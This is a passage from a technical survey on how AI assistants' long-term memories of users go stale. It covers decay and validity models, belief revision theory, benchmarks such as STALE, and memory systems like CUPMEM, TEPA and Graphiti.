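The average life of such a fact is 1/*r*. Its age is the time since the agent last had evidence that it was true, so a confirmation from the user resets the age to zero, but a retrieval does not.

| Fact | Average life | Age | Chance it is still true | Time to fall to 50% |
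|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 4 years | 1 year | 0.78 | 2.8 years |
| Travel plan | 14 days | 30 days | 0.12 | 9.7 days |
| Birthplace | Unlimited | Any | 1 | Never |

The formula looks like many decay rules, but its rate depends on the kind of fact. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running agents over long periods, gives every fact a default half-life of 30 days. At that rate, confidence in a job or a birthplace falls from 100% to 0.02% after a year, while confidence in the month-old travel plan is still 50%. The rate is much too fast for the job and the birthplace, and too slow for the travel plan.

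Search engines can measure how often pages change by revisiting them. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, tested their methods on data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* cites a large study in which 23% of all pages and 40% of commercial pages changed daily. An assistant cannot recheck the facts of a user's life this way. It could take a rate of change from public statistics on how long people keep their jobs, or infer one from how the user speaks.

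The wording helps only if the memory system keeps it. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, found that memory systems often turn "I am working at Corvida", which may suggest a temporary job, into "The user works at Corvida". In 210 of 381 matched pairs, the models that write the notes dropped the "-ing" form but kept the simple present, and the reverse never happened. When GLM-5.2 read the notes, it acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes but only 40% of the "is working" notes. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, absent in some other models and reversed in one, so the cue helps only some models.

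### Where the model fails

Few facts change at a constant rate. A travel plan with a known end date is valid until that date, so the date is a better guide than any average. Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose half of all jobs last one year on average and half last seven, and jobs within each group end at a constant rate. The chance that a job is still current after one year is then 62%, while a single rate based on the overall average of four years would give 78%.

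The formula also applies only when nothing else is known, and a single remark can change the probability far more than a year of ageing does. Suppose the user mentions her "first week", and such a remark is ten times as likely from someone who has changed jobs as from someone who has not. The odds that the old job is current fall from 3.5 to 0.35, and the probability falls from 78% to 26%.

Mullick and Tüzün (2026) prove in *Fortunate Recall* that no score based only on similarity and age can always rank current facts above replaced ones. Suppose a user said 60 days ago that she takes her coffee black. Two days ago, she said either that she had switched to oat milk or that she had ordered an oat-milk coffee for her brother. If the two possible remarks are equally similar to the question "How does she take her coffee?", the score ranks the older and newer records in the same order either way,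 so it is wrong in one case. Changing the decay rate does not help, because the score still contains no information about whether the newer remark replaces the older one.

### Multiplying need by validity

In the rational analysis of memory, the expected gain from a memory is *pG*, where *p* is the probability that it will be needed and *G* is the gain from finding it. If a record is useful only while it is true, and need and truth are independent, the expected gain becomes *pvG*, where *v* is the probability that the record is still true. Multiplying by *v* ranks records differently from adding a bonus for recency.

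Suppose the user asks for help with a visa application. The need probabilities below are invented, the birthplace record is five years old, and the recency score halves every 30 days.

| Record | Need | Recency | Validity | Need + recency | Need × validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Employer, stored a year ago | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
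| Old travel plan, stored 30 days ago | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

Adding recency to need ranks the old travel plan first. Multiplying need by recency would be no better, because it would reduce the scores for the birthplace and the employer almost to zero. Multiplication helps here because the second factor estimates whether each kind of fact is still true.

Acting on an outdated record can also do harm. If a true record brings a gain of *G* and an outdated one a loss of *L*, acting without a check is worthwhile only when *vG* > (1 − *v*)*L*, or

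*v* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so a job record with a validity of 0.78 is good enough to personalise a draft that the user will read. If the assistant is about to send her medical certificate to the employer's personnel department, the loss might be nine times the gain. The threshold is then 0.9, so the assistant should ask first. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) also concludes that the need for a check depends on the memory, the action and the harm an error would do. It treats the problem as a choice between declining to act and using one of several checks that differ in reliability and the resources they require.

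The assumption that need and validity are independent often fails. Someone who has just changed jobs is likely to ask about payroll and commuting, so the agent most needs her employer's name just when the stored name is wrong. For questions about the past, validity must instead mean the chance that a fact was true at the time in question. A new fact can also make old ones useful. In an example from *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), a user changes employer, and answering a question may then require an older record of where the new employer is located.

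Mullick and Tüzün's system multiplies a relevance score by e^(−*λa*), where *a* is the fact's age and *λ* depends on which of 11 categories the fact belongs to. Another factor lowers the score when a later fact replaces this one. The formula has the same form as the validity model, but its rates are not realistic estimates of how fast facts change. Facts about identity, including the user's employer, have a base half-life of 19 days, while a job that lasts four years on average has a half-life more than 50 times as long. Mullick and Tüzün set the rates by hand, partly to stop some categories from crowding out others, so the age factor is a ranking weight and not the probability that a fact is still true. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) instead describes a system in which a small neural network learns to score current memories above outdated ones. The system combines this score with relevance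 through an adjustable weight.

### An allergy mentioned once, five years ago

A penicillin allergy that the user mentioned once, five years ago, has an activation of −3.8 in ACT-R. With the settings from the nurse example and no help from context, the chance of recall is about 1 in 1,800. The validity model does much better because allergies change slowly. Some people outgrow them, but wrongly avoiding one antibiotic usually does far less harm than wrongly prescribing it.

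Among drift methods, a sliding window discards the allergy with everything else from that year, while ADWIN would keep it because there is no sign of a change. *When to Forget*, which scores memories by the outcomes of tasks, classifies a memory with few retrievals as "uncertain" and advises against retiring it. That is the right decision here, but there will never be much evidence for scoring a memory that the agent hardly ever retrieves.

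Even a valid record that is still in the store may not be retrieved when it is needed. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 facts, each placed in a long conversation history and followed by 38 more sessions. In one case, a user with a tree-nut allergy later asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. Six memory systems recalled the facts in up to 100% of cases when asked directly, but applied them to indirect requests in at most 14.4% of cases. The same language model succeeded in 84.0% of cases when the fact was already in its input. The benchmark leaves out requests that resemble the stored fact, so it measures the hardest cases, and the systems would probably do better on typical requests.

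A simple system that always kept a profile of the user in view reached 68.8%. The rational analysis supports this approach, since the gain is large and a line of text uses few resources. But the choice of what to keep in view has to be based on the gain itself, because neither past use nor similarity would select the allergy.

### An employer recalled daily who changed yesterday

Suppose an assistant has recalled the user's employer once a day for a year, and yesterday it recorded that she had started a new job. In ACT-R, the old employer's name has an activation of 3.6 and the new one has an activation of 0. If the assistant used only the new name from then on, once a day, its activation would take about 132 days to match the old one's.

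MemoryBank's rule gives a similar result. After 365 uses, the memory of the old employer would take 254 days without use to fall to half its retention, while the memory of the new employer would fall to 37% in a day.

Daily use of the record doesn't affect the validity model's estimate, but the model cannot detect that the user changed jobs yesterday. If she last confirmed her job a year ago, the model still gives a probability of 0.78 that the record is true. A drift detector could raise an alarm only if each use tested the record, for example by logging in to the employer's calendar. Otherwise, the assistant can learn of the change only if the user mentions her new job or the assistant asks.

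### A seasonal habit

Suppose a user cycles to work for 120 days each summer and takes the bus for the rest of the year. After 240 days on the bus, ACT-R gives cycling an activation of 1.9 and the bus 3.4, so it retains the old habit but ranks it second on the first morning of the new season. The validity model does worse because it doesn't allow a fact to become true again. With an average life of 120 days, the cycling habit has a 14% chance of being current after 240 days, and that chance keeps falling as summer approaches.

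A small change allows this. If a true fact becomes false at rate *r* and a false one becomes true again at rate *s*, the probability is

*v*(*a*) = *s*/(*r* + *s*) + (*r*/(*r* + *s*)) e^(−(*r* + *s*)*a*)

For a habit that lasts 120 days on average and returns after 240, this gives a 37% chance that she is cycling after 240 days, which then levels off at 33%, the share of the year she spends cycling. The calendar is still a much better guide, because the assistant can store "cycles to work from May to August", which stays true all year.

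*A Normative Theory of Forgetting* (Brea, Urbanczik and Senn, 2014) uses a model of this kind to explain forgetting in fruit flies. A fly learns that an odour signals sugar or an electric shock, but the association can change. In the model, an optimal fly's belief drifts back towards the long-run average at a rate that depends on how fast the world changes. The fly can also learn that rate. Real flies forget more slowly after training spread over a long period, which suggests a stable world, and faster after rapid reversals, which suggest an unstable one. This theory of biological memory includes an estimate of validity, so the distinction between need and validity does not neatly match the one between psychology and statistics.

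The model also explains why flies forget punishments about twice as fast as rewards. A fly can learn whether an odour still signals punishment only by approaching it, so an optimal fly sometimes approaches even when punishment is slightly more likely. Similarly, an agent that stops using a doubtful record gets no more evidence on whether the record was right.

### What each tradition contributes

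A drift detector usually serves one prediction task, so it doesn't have to select which of ten thousand facts are relevant when a user asks for a dentist. Cognitive models are designed to make that selection. They account for the current context and the effort of searching, and they can rank a fact that the agent has encountered only once.

ACT-R's activation formula has no term for a use that went wrong. Every retrieval makes a fact more available, whether it led to a successful booking or a complaint. Drift methods are designed to let new evidence overturn a long record of success, and they can show that one kind of fact is changing faster than another. An agent needs cognitive models such as ACT-R to select candidate facts, and drift methods to avoid treating frequent use as proof that a fact is still true, though most personal facts provide too few observations for a drift test.

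### Decay set by type of content

*Caching for the Future* names its system ScrubJay-MEM after western scrub jays, birds that hide worms and peanuts. They go back for the worms while these are fresh but choose the peanuts once the worms have had time to rot. The system gives each memory a value of

*U* = *V* e^(−*πa*/*τ*)

where *V* is its base value, *a* is its age, *π* is how perishable it is and *τ* is how long it should stay useful. A language model estimates *π* and *τ* when the system stores the memory, so *π*/*τ* plays the part of *r* in the validity model.

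The test used 20 sets of 96 invented memories, ranging from today's plans to the user's occupation. Each set had 66 questions, asked after delays of up to 60 sessions. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value and correctly judged whether that value still held. In almost every case, a fact's type and the delay alone determined whether it was still valid, which should favour a system that sets decay by type.

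Even so, decay barely changed the system's overall accuracy, which was 37.1%. It helped most with short-lived facts after 20 to 25 sessions, where accuracy rose from 67% to 78%. Adding a single recency rate for all facts to an ordinary similarity search raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 37.5%. ScrubJay-MEM's validity judgments were correct 82.3% of the time with or without decay, compared with 84.1% for a random control.

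*Caching for the Future* bases its main claim on its positive score for generalisation, which mostly disappeared without decay. The measure compares accuracy after a medium delay, for which the systems had no calibration data, with accuracy after a shorter and a longer one:

accuracy(short) + accuracy(long) − 2 × accuracy(medium)

The printed formula gives a positive value when accuracy at the medium delay is lower than the average accuracy at the other two delays, yet the paper treats a positive value as success. Unless the printed formula has the wrong sign, the result is evidence against the system. All the figures come from a single random seed.

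Telling a language model how old the retrieved memories were worked better than decay. The model scored 62.7% when it read the memories, and 67.2% when the prompt also gave their ages and explained how quickly each type goes out of date. ScrubJay-MEM scored lower partly because it returns a stored memory as its answer, without a model to interpret it. On a separate test in which newer facts replaced older ones, ScrubJay-MEM, whose decay suppressed facts that the test required, scored 7.6, compared with 21.5 for BM25, the word-matching method.

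Mullick and Tüzün found a larger effect on 516 questions about 40 invented people. Replacing category-specific decay rates with a uniform rate cut the pass rate from 73% to 66%. Also removing a step that searches within the relevant category cut it to 61%. But in another version of their system, removing the categories altogether and keeping only the rules for replaced, expired and retracted facts did not significantly change the share of correct answers. The main difference was that unsupported answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%, because the model declined to answer less often. Knowing the type of fact seems to help the model more with deciding when to decline than with finding the right answer.

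### When old memories are worse than none

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a memory that used to work becomes wrong. A simulated agent chose a tool for each task and then learned whether it had succeeded. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks: a stable phase, one with slight changes, a full reversal in which the previously correct tool stopped working, and a return to the original state. The task looked much the same throughout, so the agent could detect the reversal only from its own successes and failures. The table gives average success during the reversal over 50 runs.

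| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Keep every memory active (append-only) | 21% |
| Prefer recent memories | about 21% |
| Replace a memory when another tool succeeds | 21% |
| No memory | 31% |
| Clear memory after failures | 80% |
| TEPA | 95% |

The agent without memory chose the right tool about a third of the time, while the agents with old memories kept choosing the wrong one. Memory does more harm than good when *ξη* > *b*, where *ξ* is the chance that an outdated memory reaches the agent, *η* is the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* is the benefit of the agent's other memories. Replacing old memories with new ones did not help because this method stored only successes. The old tool therefore stayed in memory until the agent happened to find another that worked.

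TEPA counts the results that support each memory (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*). It estimates the memory's validity as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) and withdraws the memory if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A memory with ten supporting results would need 25 contradictions before it was withdrawn, so a separate rule uses recent results and can withdraw a memory after as few as three. TEPA archives withdrawn memories, and new evidence can restore them. The agent made about two mistakes in the 40 tasks, mostly just after the reversal, but its success rate fell to 21% when TEPA could not withdraw memories.

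These tests, including a version with real files that gave almost the same results, used fixed programs instead of language models. They show how much harm outdated memories can do to an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them. The agent also received reliable labels for which memories concerned the same thing. When 20% of the labels were wrong, TEPA's success fell to 78%. In tests with a language model, TEPA and a rule that kept only the latest value both scored 89% on simple factual updates that stated the new value outright. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4% and keeping everything scored 8%.

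In a test of changing preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new memories before relying on them succeeded 91% of the time over the whole run. This was not statistically different from the success rate with no memory. This version removed the harm from outdated preferences but did not make the remaining memories useful.

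## Recognising that new information replaces an old belief

TEPA withdraws a memory only after it has failed several times. A user can report a change in one sentence, but the agent then has to work out which beliefs the change affects. In the simplest case, the new information supersedes (replaces) a stored fact about the same thing.

How hard it is to recognise a replacement depends on what the user says. "I've moved from Leeds to Bristol" is an explicit correction, because the user mentions the old fact and rejects it. The remark about the Bristol lease is an implied replacement, because it concerns the same attribute, her home, but doesn't mention Leeds. A propagated conflict is less direct still, because the new information concerns a different attribute. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions that she has broken her leg. The assistant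 should stop assuming that she cycles, even though it doesn't yet know how she will get to work.

Chao and colleagues call the last two cases implicit conflicts. They define an implicit conflict as one in which the new message, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, makes the old belief untenable, but nobody in the conversation has said that the belief is out of date.

### When the user states the change

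Recognising an explicit replacement is mostly a matter of tracking which statement is newest. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested a program that always accepts the newest statement about a fact. Without any learning, it correctly answered 80.25% of the questions in the part of MemoryAgentBench that covers conflicting facts. Two language models that read the full list of facts got only 84.7% and 82.6% of the same questions right. Some of the program's failures are due to errors in the benchmark. For example, a later statement makes Grosseto the capital of India, but the official answer is still New Delhi.

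Applying the rule requires identifying which statements concern the same fact, which can mean matching different names for the same person or place. Once this is done, more elaborate checks may add little. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks an agent's old memories against everything that has changed since, and found no consistent benefit on Memora, a benchmark with explicit replacements.

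Two conflicting records can also both be right. A user may prefer an aisle seat on short flights and a window seat on long ones, and a rule that keeps only the latest statement would lose one of these preferences. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) measured how often memory systems preserved all the information that defines such a conflict. Letta did so in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-mem and MemOS in fewer than half.

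### Revising beliefs with as little change as possible

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied how to revise beliefs since long before language models. The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything that follows logically from them. There are three ways to change the set:

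| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expansion, *K* + *p* | Add *p* and whatever follows from it |
| Contraction, *K* ÷ *p* | Give up *p*, and enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows |
| Revision, *K* \* *p* | Add *p* and give up whatever contradicts it |

Contraction does not assert the opposite. Someone who gives up the belief that a shop is open on Sundays need not believe that it is closed. Revision combines the other two operations, first making room for the new belief and then adding it:

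*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

The guiding principle is to give up no more beliefs than necessary, which is called minimal change. Suppose an assistant believes that the user lives in Leeds, that nobody lives in two cities at once, and that she is allergic to penicillin. It then learns that she lives in Bristol. The assistant keeps the belief about the allergy because it isn't part of the contradiction. It must give up either the Leeds address or the rule about living in one city, and logic alone does not determine which. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of how readily the believer would give up each belief. For most users the assistant should give up the Leeds address, but if the user is a student with a term-time address, it should give up the rule instead.

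One objection to the theory is that it needs such a ranking, and no agent has ranked everything it believes. Another is that no real memory can hold every logical consequence of its contents.

Another objection concerns the recovery postulate, which holds that someone who gives up a belief and later readopts it should regain all their original beliefs. Suppose an assistant reads "my dog Biscuit" in a message and concludes that the user has a pet. She explains that the message was a passage from her novel, so the assistant gives up the belief that she has a pet, and with it the belief that she has a dog. A month later, she mentions that she does have a pet. Under the recovery postulate, the assistant must again believe that she has a dog called Biscuit, although the pet could be a cat. This happens because, under minimal change, the assistant kept the belief "If she has a pet, she has a dog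 called Biscuit." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* notes that the postulate holds in AGM but not in closely related models that use belief bases. A belief base contains only selected sentences and not all their consequences, which makes it a better model of an agent's memory store.

AGM revision also assumes that the old and new information describe the same state of the world. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of the user's two laptops is at her office, and she then says the work laptop is there. If she is reporting where it has been all along, the other laptop must be elsewhere. If she has just brought it in, both could now be there. Logicians call the first kind of change revision and the second update. The move to Bristol is an update, and an assistant that treated it as correcting an error would conclude that she had never lived in Leeds.

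### Recording the reasons for each belief

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. When a reason is withdrawn, the program re-examines the beliefs that depended on it and keeps those that still have enough support.

Suppose the user in Leeds also said that she works at a hospital there, and the assistant drew conclusions from the two facts. The last column shows what happens if the assistant withdraws the home address.

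| Belief | Reasons on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She works at a hospital in Leeds | She said so | Kept |
| She needs a dentist in Leeds | Home address | Withdrawn |
| Her commute is short | Home address and workplace together | Withdrawn |
| She is in Leeds on weekdays | Either home address or workplace | Kept |
| Lunch suggestions should be in Leeds | She is in Leeds on weekdays | Kept |

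The system would needlessly remove the last two beliefs if it deleted everything that had depended on the address, and it would wrongly keep the short commute if it kept every belief that has any reason left. It therefore has to record whether each reason supports a belief on its own or only in combination with the others.

Such a system can miss an outdated belief when nobody has recorded what the belief depends on. In the example, the user has probably changed jobs as well as homes, because Leeds and Bristol are about 200 miles apart by road. But she stated her address and her workplace separately, and neither is recorded as a reason for the other, so the system keeps the hospital job. It also keeps the belief that she cycles to work after she breaks her leg, because nobody recorded that cycling depends on two healthy legs. Doyle's system lets a belief depend on the absence of another,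 as in "she cycles to work unless she is injured", but someone has to think of each exception in advance.

Current agents also tend to lose the information that such a system needs. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that most of the memory systems it tested recalled current and previous values better than they recalled where a value came from or when it changed.

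### How many conclusions need repair

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, tested reason-tracking in agent memory. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong, and stored the conclusions it drew from them. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant then answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when its outdated conclusions stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers removed them.

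Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact had become wrong. For example, if a rule requires *A* or *B* and both seemed true, the conclusion still holds when *A* turns out to be false. The researchers therefore asked a language model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links found only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but across all chain lengths it found 95 to 100% of those that had become wrong.

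| Links recorded | Wrong conclusions reached |
|---|---|
| Supporting memories chosen by the model | 98–100% |
| The same number of links, chosen at random | 66–68% |
| Only facts whose change alone would reverse the conclusion | 83–85% |

The last method fails when a conclusion has more support than it needs. If a rule requires two of four conditions and three are met, no single change reverses the result, so the method records no reasons for it. Two later changes can then make the conclusion wrong without the system detecting it. The model's links worked because they nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion.

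Selective links reduced the tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) needed for repairs, but took more tokens to record. One model used about 102,000 tokens per simulation to identify the reasons, and saved only about 2,100 to 2,500 on repairs. The links also saved less when each fact led to the next in a chain, as in questions from MemoryAgentBench, because almost every dependent conclusion changed. Chae and colleagues told the system which facts they had corrected, so their results do not show whether an agent can recognise a change for itself.

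### The STALE benchmark

STALE, which Chao and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether an agent can recognise a change that nobody announces. It contains 400 scenarios, half of them implied replacements and half propagated conflicts. Language models wrote the old and new statements in each scenario, and the researchers reviewed every scenario by hand. Each pair appears in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material.

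For each scenario, the researchers asked three questions. In the cycling example, they are roughly:

- Does the user still cycle to work? This tests state resolution, or whether the model recognises that the old belief no longer holds.
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike? This tests premise resistance, or whether the model notices that the question assumes something outdated.
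- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? This tests implicit policy adaptation, or whether the model acts on the change without a prompt to do so.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each kind of question. Gemini, Qwen, Claude and the two GPT models read the history directly, though GPT-4o-mini needed a shortened version. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository.

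| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: direct | 92 | 76 | 50.5 | 35 | 30 | 52.5 | 91 |
| Replacement: assumed | 30 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| Replacement: practical | 71 | 39 | 42.5 | 29 | 11 | 23.5 | 32 |
| Propagated: direct | 69 | 42 | 21 | 9 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89 |
| Propagated: assumed | 14 | 3.5 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 75 |
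| Propagated: practical | 55 | 23 | 36.5 | 17 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the plain models, at 55.2%. It recognised 92% of implied replacements when asked directly, but only 30% when the question assumed the old fact. So in most of these scenarios, the model could work out that the user had moved, but still gave advice for the old city when the question assumed she lived there. It did worse on propagated conflicts for all three questions.

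The new statements are evidence of a change but don't prove it, and the scoring allows for some of this doubt. The user might have signed the Bristol lease for her son. In one of STALE's propagated conflicts, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. This is supposed to rule out Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A model passes the direct question if it recognises that the old information is *possibly* out of date, and it passes the second if it mentions the new circumstances. For example, an assistant would pass if it responded to a request for a cycling route by asking "Has your leg healed?"

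A language model scored the answers and agreed with human judges on 95.8% of a sample of 240. It was slightly too strict, especially on practical requests, where it rejected about one in six answers that people accepted. The scores for those requests may be somewhat low, but the model's strictness does not explain the sharp drop in scores on questions that assume the old fact.

### Why retrieving the new statement was not enough

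Chao and colleagues examined LightMem in detail because it did best among the existing memory systems. LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases for the direct question and the question that assumes the old fact. Even when it retrieved that evidence, it failed the direct question 56.1% of the time and the other question 99.0% of the time.

The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. It retrieved the three most relevant existing entries to check whether they needed changing, and in 60.5% of cases these included the old evidence. But it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The old and new statements then both stayed in memory, and the wording of a later question could determine which ranked higher.

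In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly answered that the user had moved when asked whether they still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

The plain models may fail for a similar reason. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to one part of its input while processing another, in two Qwen models. The models attended to both the old and the new conversation while processing the question, but they attended little to the old conversation while processing the new one, so there was little sign that they had reconciled the two before the question arrived. Correct answers to practical requests tended to involve relatively more attention to the new conversation. These correlations come from small samples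 and do not establish the cause.

### CUPMEM decides when it stores

CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, is designed to resolve conflicts before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into ten areas of life, such as health and transport, each with several slots. Some slots, such as the user's current home, normally hold one value, while others can hold several.

When the user mentions her broken leg, CUPMEM records a new state under health, then looks for old memories that the injury might affect. It searches the area the new statement directly concerns, then other areas where a language model predicts consequences, such as transport, and finally a limited selection from the rest of the store. Searching beyond the first area is meant to catch propagated conflicts.

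A language model then classifies each old memory as still active, stale, replaced by a new value, or leaving the current state unknown. The last option matters for the user with the broken leg because she is probably not cycling, but her injury doesn't indicate how she travels instead. CUPMEM keeps stale memories as history. When a user asks a question, the system checks the question's assumptions and blocks any that it has already classified as outdated.

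CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, while the model alone scored 8.7%. On questions that assumed the old fact, accuracy rose from zero to 78% for implied replacements and 75% for propagated conflicts. This is strong evidence for deciding whether new information replaces an old belief when the new information is stored, at least if each history contains one important change.

CUPMEM still got only 32% and 43% of practical requests right, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it recognised most of the changes when asked directly. It also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its fixed list of slots restricts what it can track, and Chao and colleagues describe it as a prototype for this problem, not a general memory system.

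### Later results on STALE

*The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) still gave 55.2% as the best model's score, but other researchers had already improved on it by adding checks around a model.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave short excerpts from each history, instead of the whole text, to Claude Sonnet 5. The model scored 39.5% on its own, but this is not a fair measure of it because the excerpts contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios. When a second stage checked and corrected its answers, the score rose to 73.6%. The original benchmark's scoring model gave almost the same result, 73.8%.

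The second stage, StateAuditor, is meant to catch outdated assumptions that an answer relies on but doesn't state. A weekend plan can depend on the user living in Seattle without saying so, and a program that checks only the plan's claims would miss that assumption. When GPT-5.5 checked answers this way, it found the outdated assumption in all the answers to questions that assumed the old fact, but in only 38% of the answers to practical requests. Besides checking the answer's claims, StateAuditor lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the answer fits each change. It scored 80.5% on practical requests after implied replacements and 75.5% after propagated conflicts, about 2.5 and 1.8 times CUPMEM's scores, though StateAuditor used a stronger underlying model.

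Such checks can detect changes that did not happen. StateAuditor rewrote 80% of answers in cases without a conflict, mostly to add an often unnecessary question for the user. A version that made corrections without adding these questions rewrote only 3% of such answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE.

Xiong and colleagues used STALE's propagated conflicts in a different test, in which one agent leaves a team of five and, when it returns, must decide which of its memories still hold. With Gemini 3 Flash, TRACE scored 88.8%, and the best alternative with the same model scored 70.3%. On a smaller set of cases with a Qwen3.5 model, CUPMEM scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per case, compared with 500,000 for TRACE.

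These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because the format changed. The results also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so 55.2% may not be the current limit of plain models.

### When a reason is withdrawn

Besides missing a change, a model can make the error of giving up a belief that still has good support. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested for this error in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

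In their simplest task, a model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority, or the one with the highest score if none does. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model correctly chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change.

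The models answered every initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. The same pattern appeared in two tests of logical reasoning:

| Task | Correct before withdrawal | After, answer should change | After, answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 93.1% | 46.7% |
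| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 81.3% | 30.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 42.3% | 28.6% |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 76.1% | 56.4% | 64.5% |

The bias towards changing an answer is common, but bAbI, a set of short stories in which the model keeps track of events, is the exception. Models also differed widely. Of the five that the researchers later trained, Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate in 17.1% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%.

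Some of the models' written reasoning suggests how the error arises. After a candidate lost priority, the models sometimes left it out of the comparison, as if it were no longer eligible. In AGM's terms, they were asked to contract their beliefs by removing "B has priority", but they acted as if they had learned that B should not be chosen.

Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised their accuracy on the unchanged candidate from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped less. It added an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on examples of one task added 31.5 to 53.2 points on that task, but training on the candidate task added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the others, so the models may have learned each task's patterns more than a general way to reconsider evidence. Park and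 colleagues tested single conversations with a fixed set of answers, so the size of the effect in an agent with months of memories is unknown.

### Weighing what remains

In the candidate task, the remaining evidence gives a definite answer. With personal facts, it often gives only a probability. Suppose the odds that the user has moved to Bristol start at 0.05. Her remark about the lease is 40 times as likely if she has moved as if she has not. She also asked how to register with a doctor in Bristol, which is 10 times as likely if she has moved. If the two remarks are otherwise independent, the odds are

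0.05 × 40 × 10 = 20

which is a probability of 95%. She then explains that the lease was for her brother. Removing the factor of 40 leaves odds of 0.5, or 33%. The assistant should no longer treat Bristol as her home, but it should not confidently return to Leeds either. Before it books a dentist, it should ask.

The assistant may also need to reassess the remaining evidence. If her second remark had been about setting up broadband in the new flat, the explanation about her brother would account for that too, and the remark's factor of 10 would fall to about 1. The odds would then return to roughly 0.05, and Leeds would again be the best answer, provided that the assistant had kept the record.

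## Deleting an old record or keeping it out of the answer

The assistant can go back to the Leeds address only if the record still exists. When it decides that new information replaces a stored fact, it can overwrite the old record, mark it as no longer true, or keep both records and choose between them each time it answers a question.

### Overwriting, invalidation and filtering

Suppose the user told the assistant about Leeds on 1 March and today is 30 April. The assistant asks where she lives now, and she says she moved to Bristol on 25 April.

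Overwriting replaces "The user lives in Leeds" with "The user lives in Bristol". The store stays small, and no later search can return Leeds. But the assistant can no longer say where the user lived in March, and if it misunderstood her, it has no earlier record to restore.

Invalidation keeps the Leeds record and gives it an end date. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the Zep memory system, works this way and keeps two timelines for each fact. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls them valid time, when something happens in the world, and transaction time, when the system records it. Zep's *Facts*, a page of developer documentation, lists four timestamps. For the two cities they would be:

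| Timestamp | Meaning | Leeds | Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid_at | When the fact became true | 1 March | 25 April |
| invalid_at | When it stopped being true | 25 April | |
| created_at | When the system stored it | 1 March | 30 April |
| expired_at | When the system marked it invalid | 30 April | |

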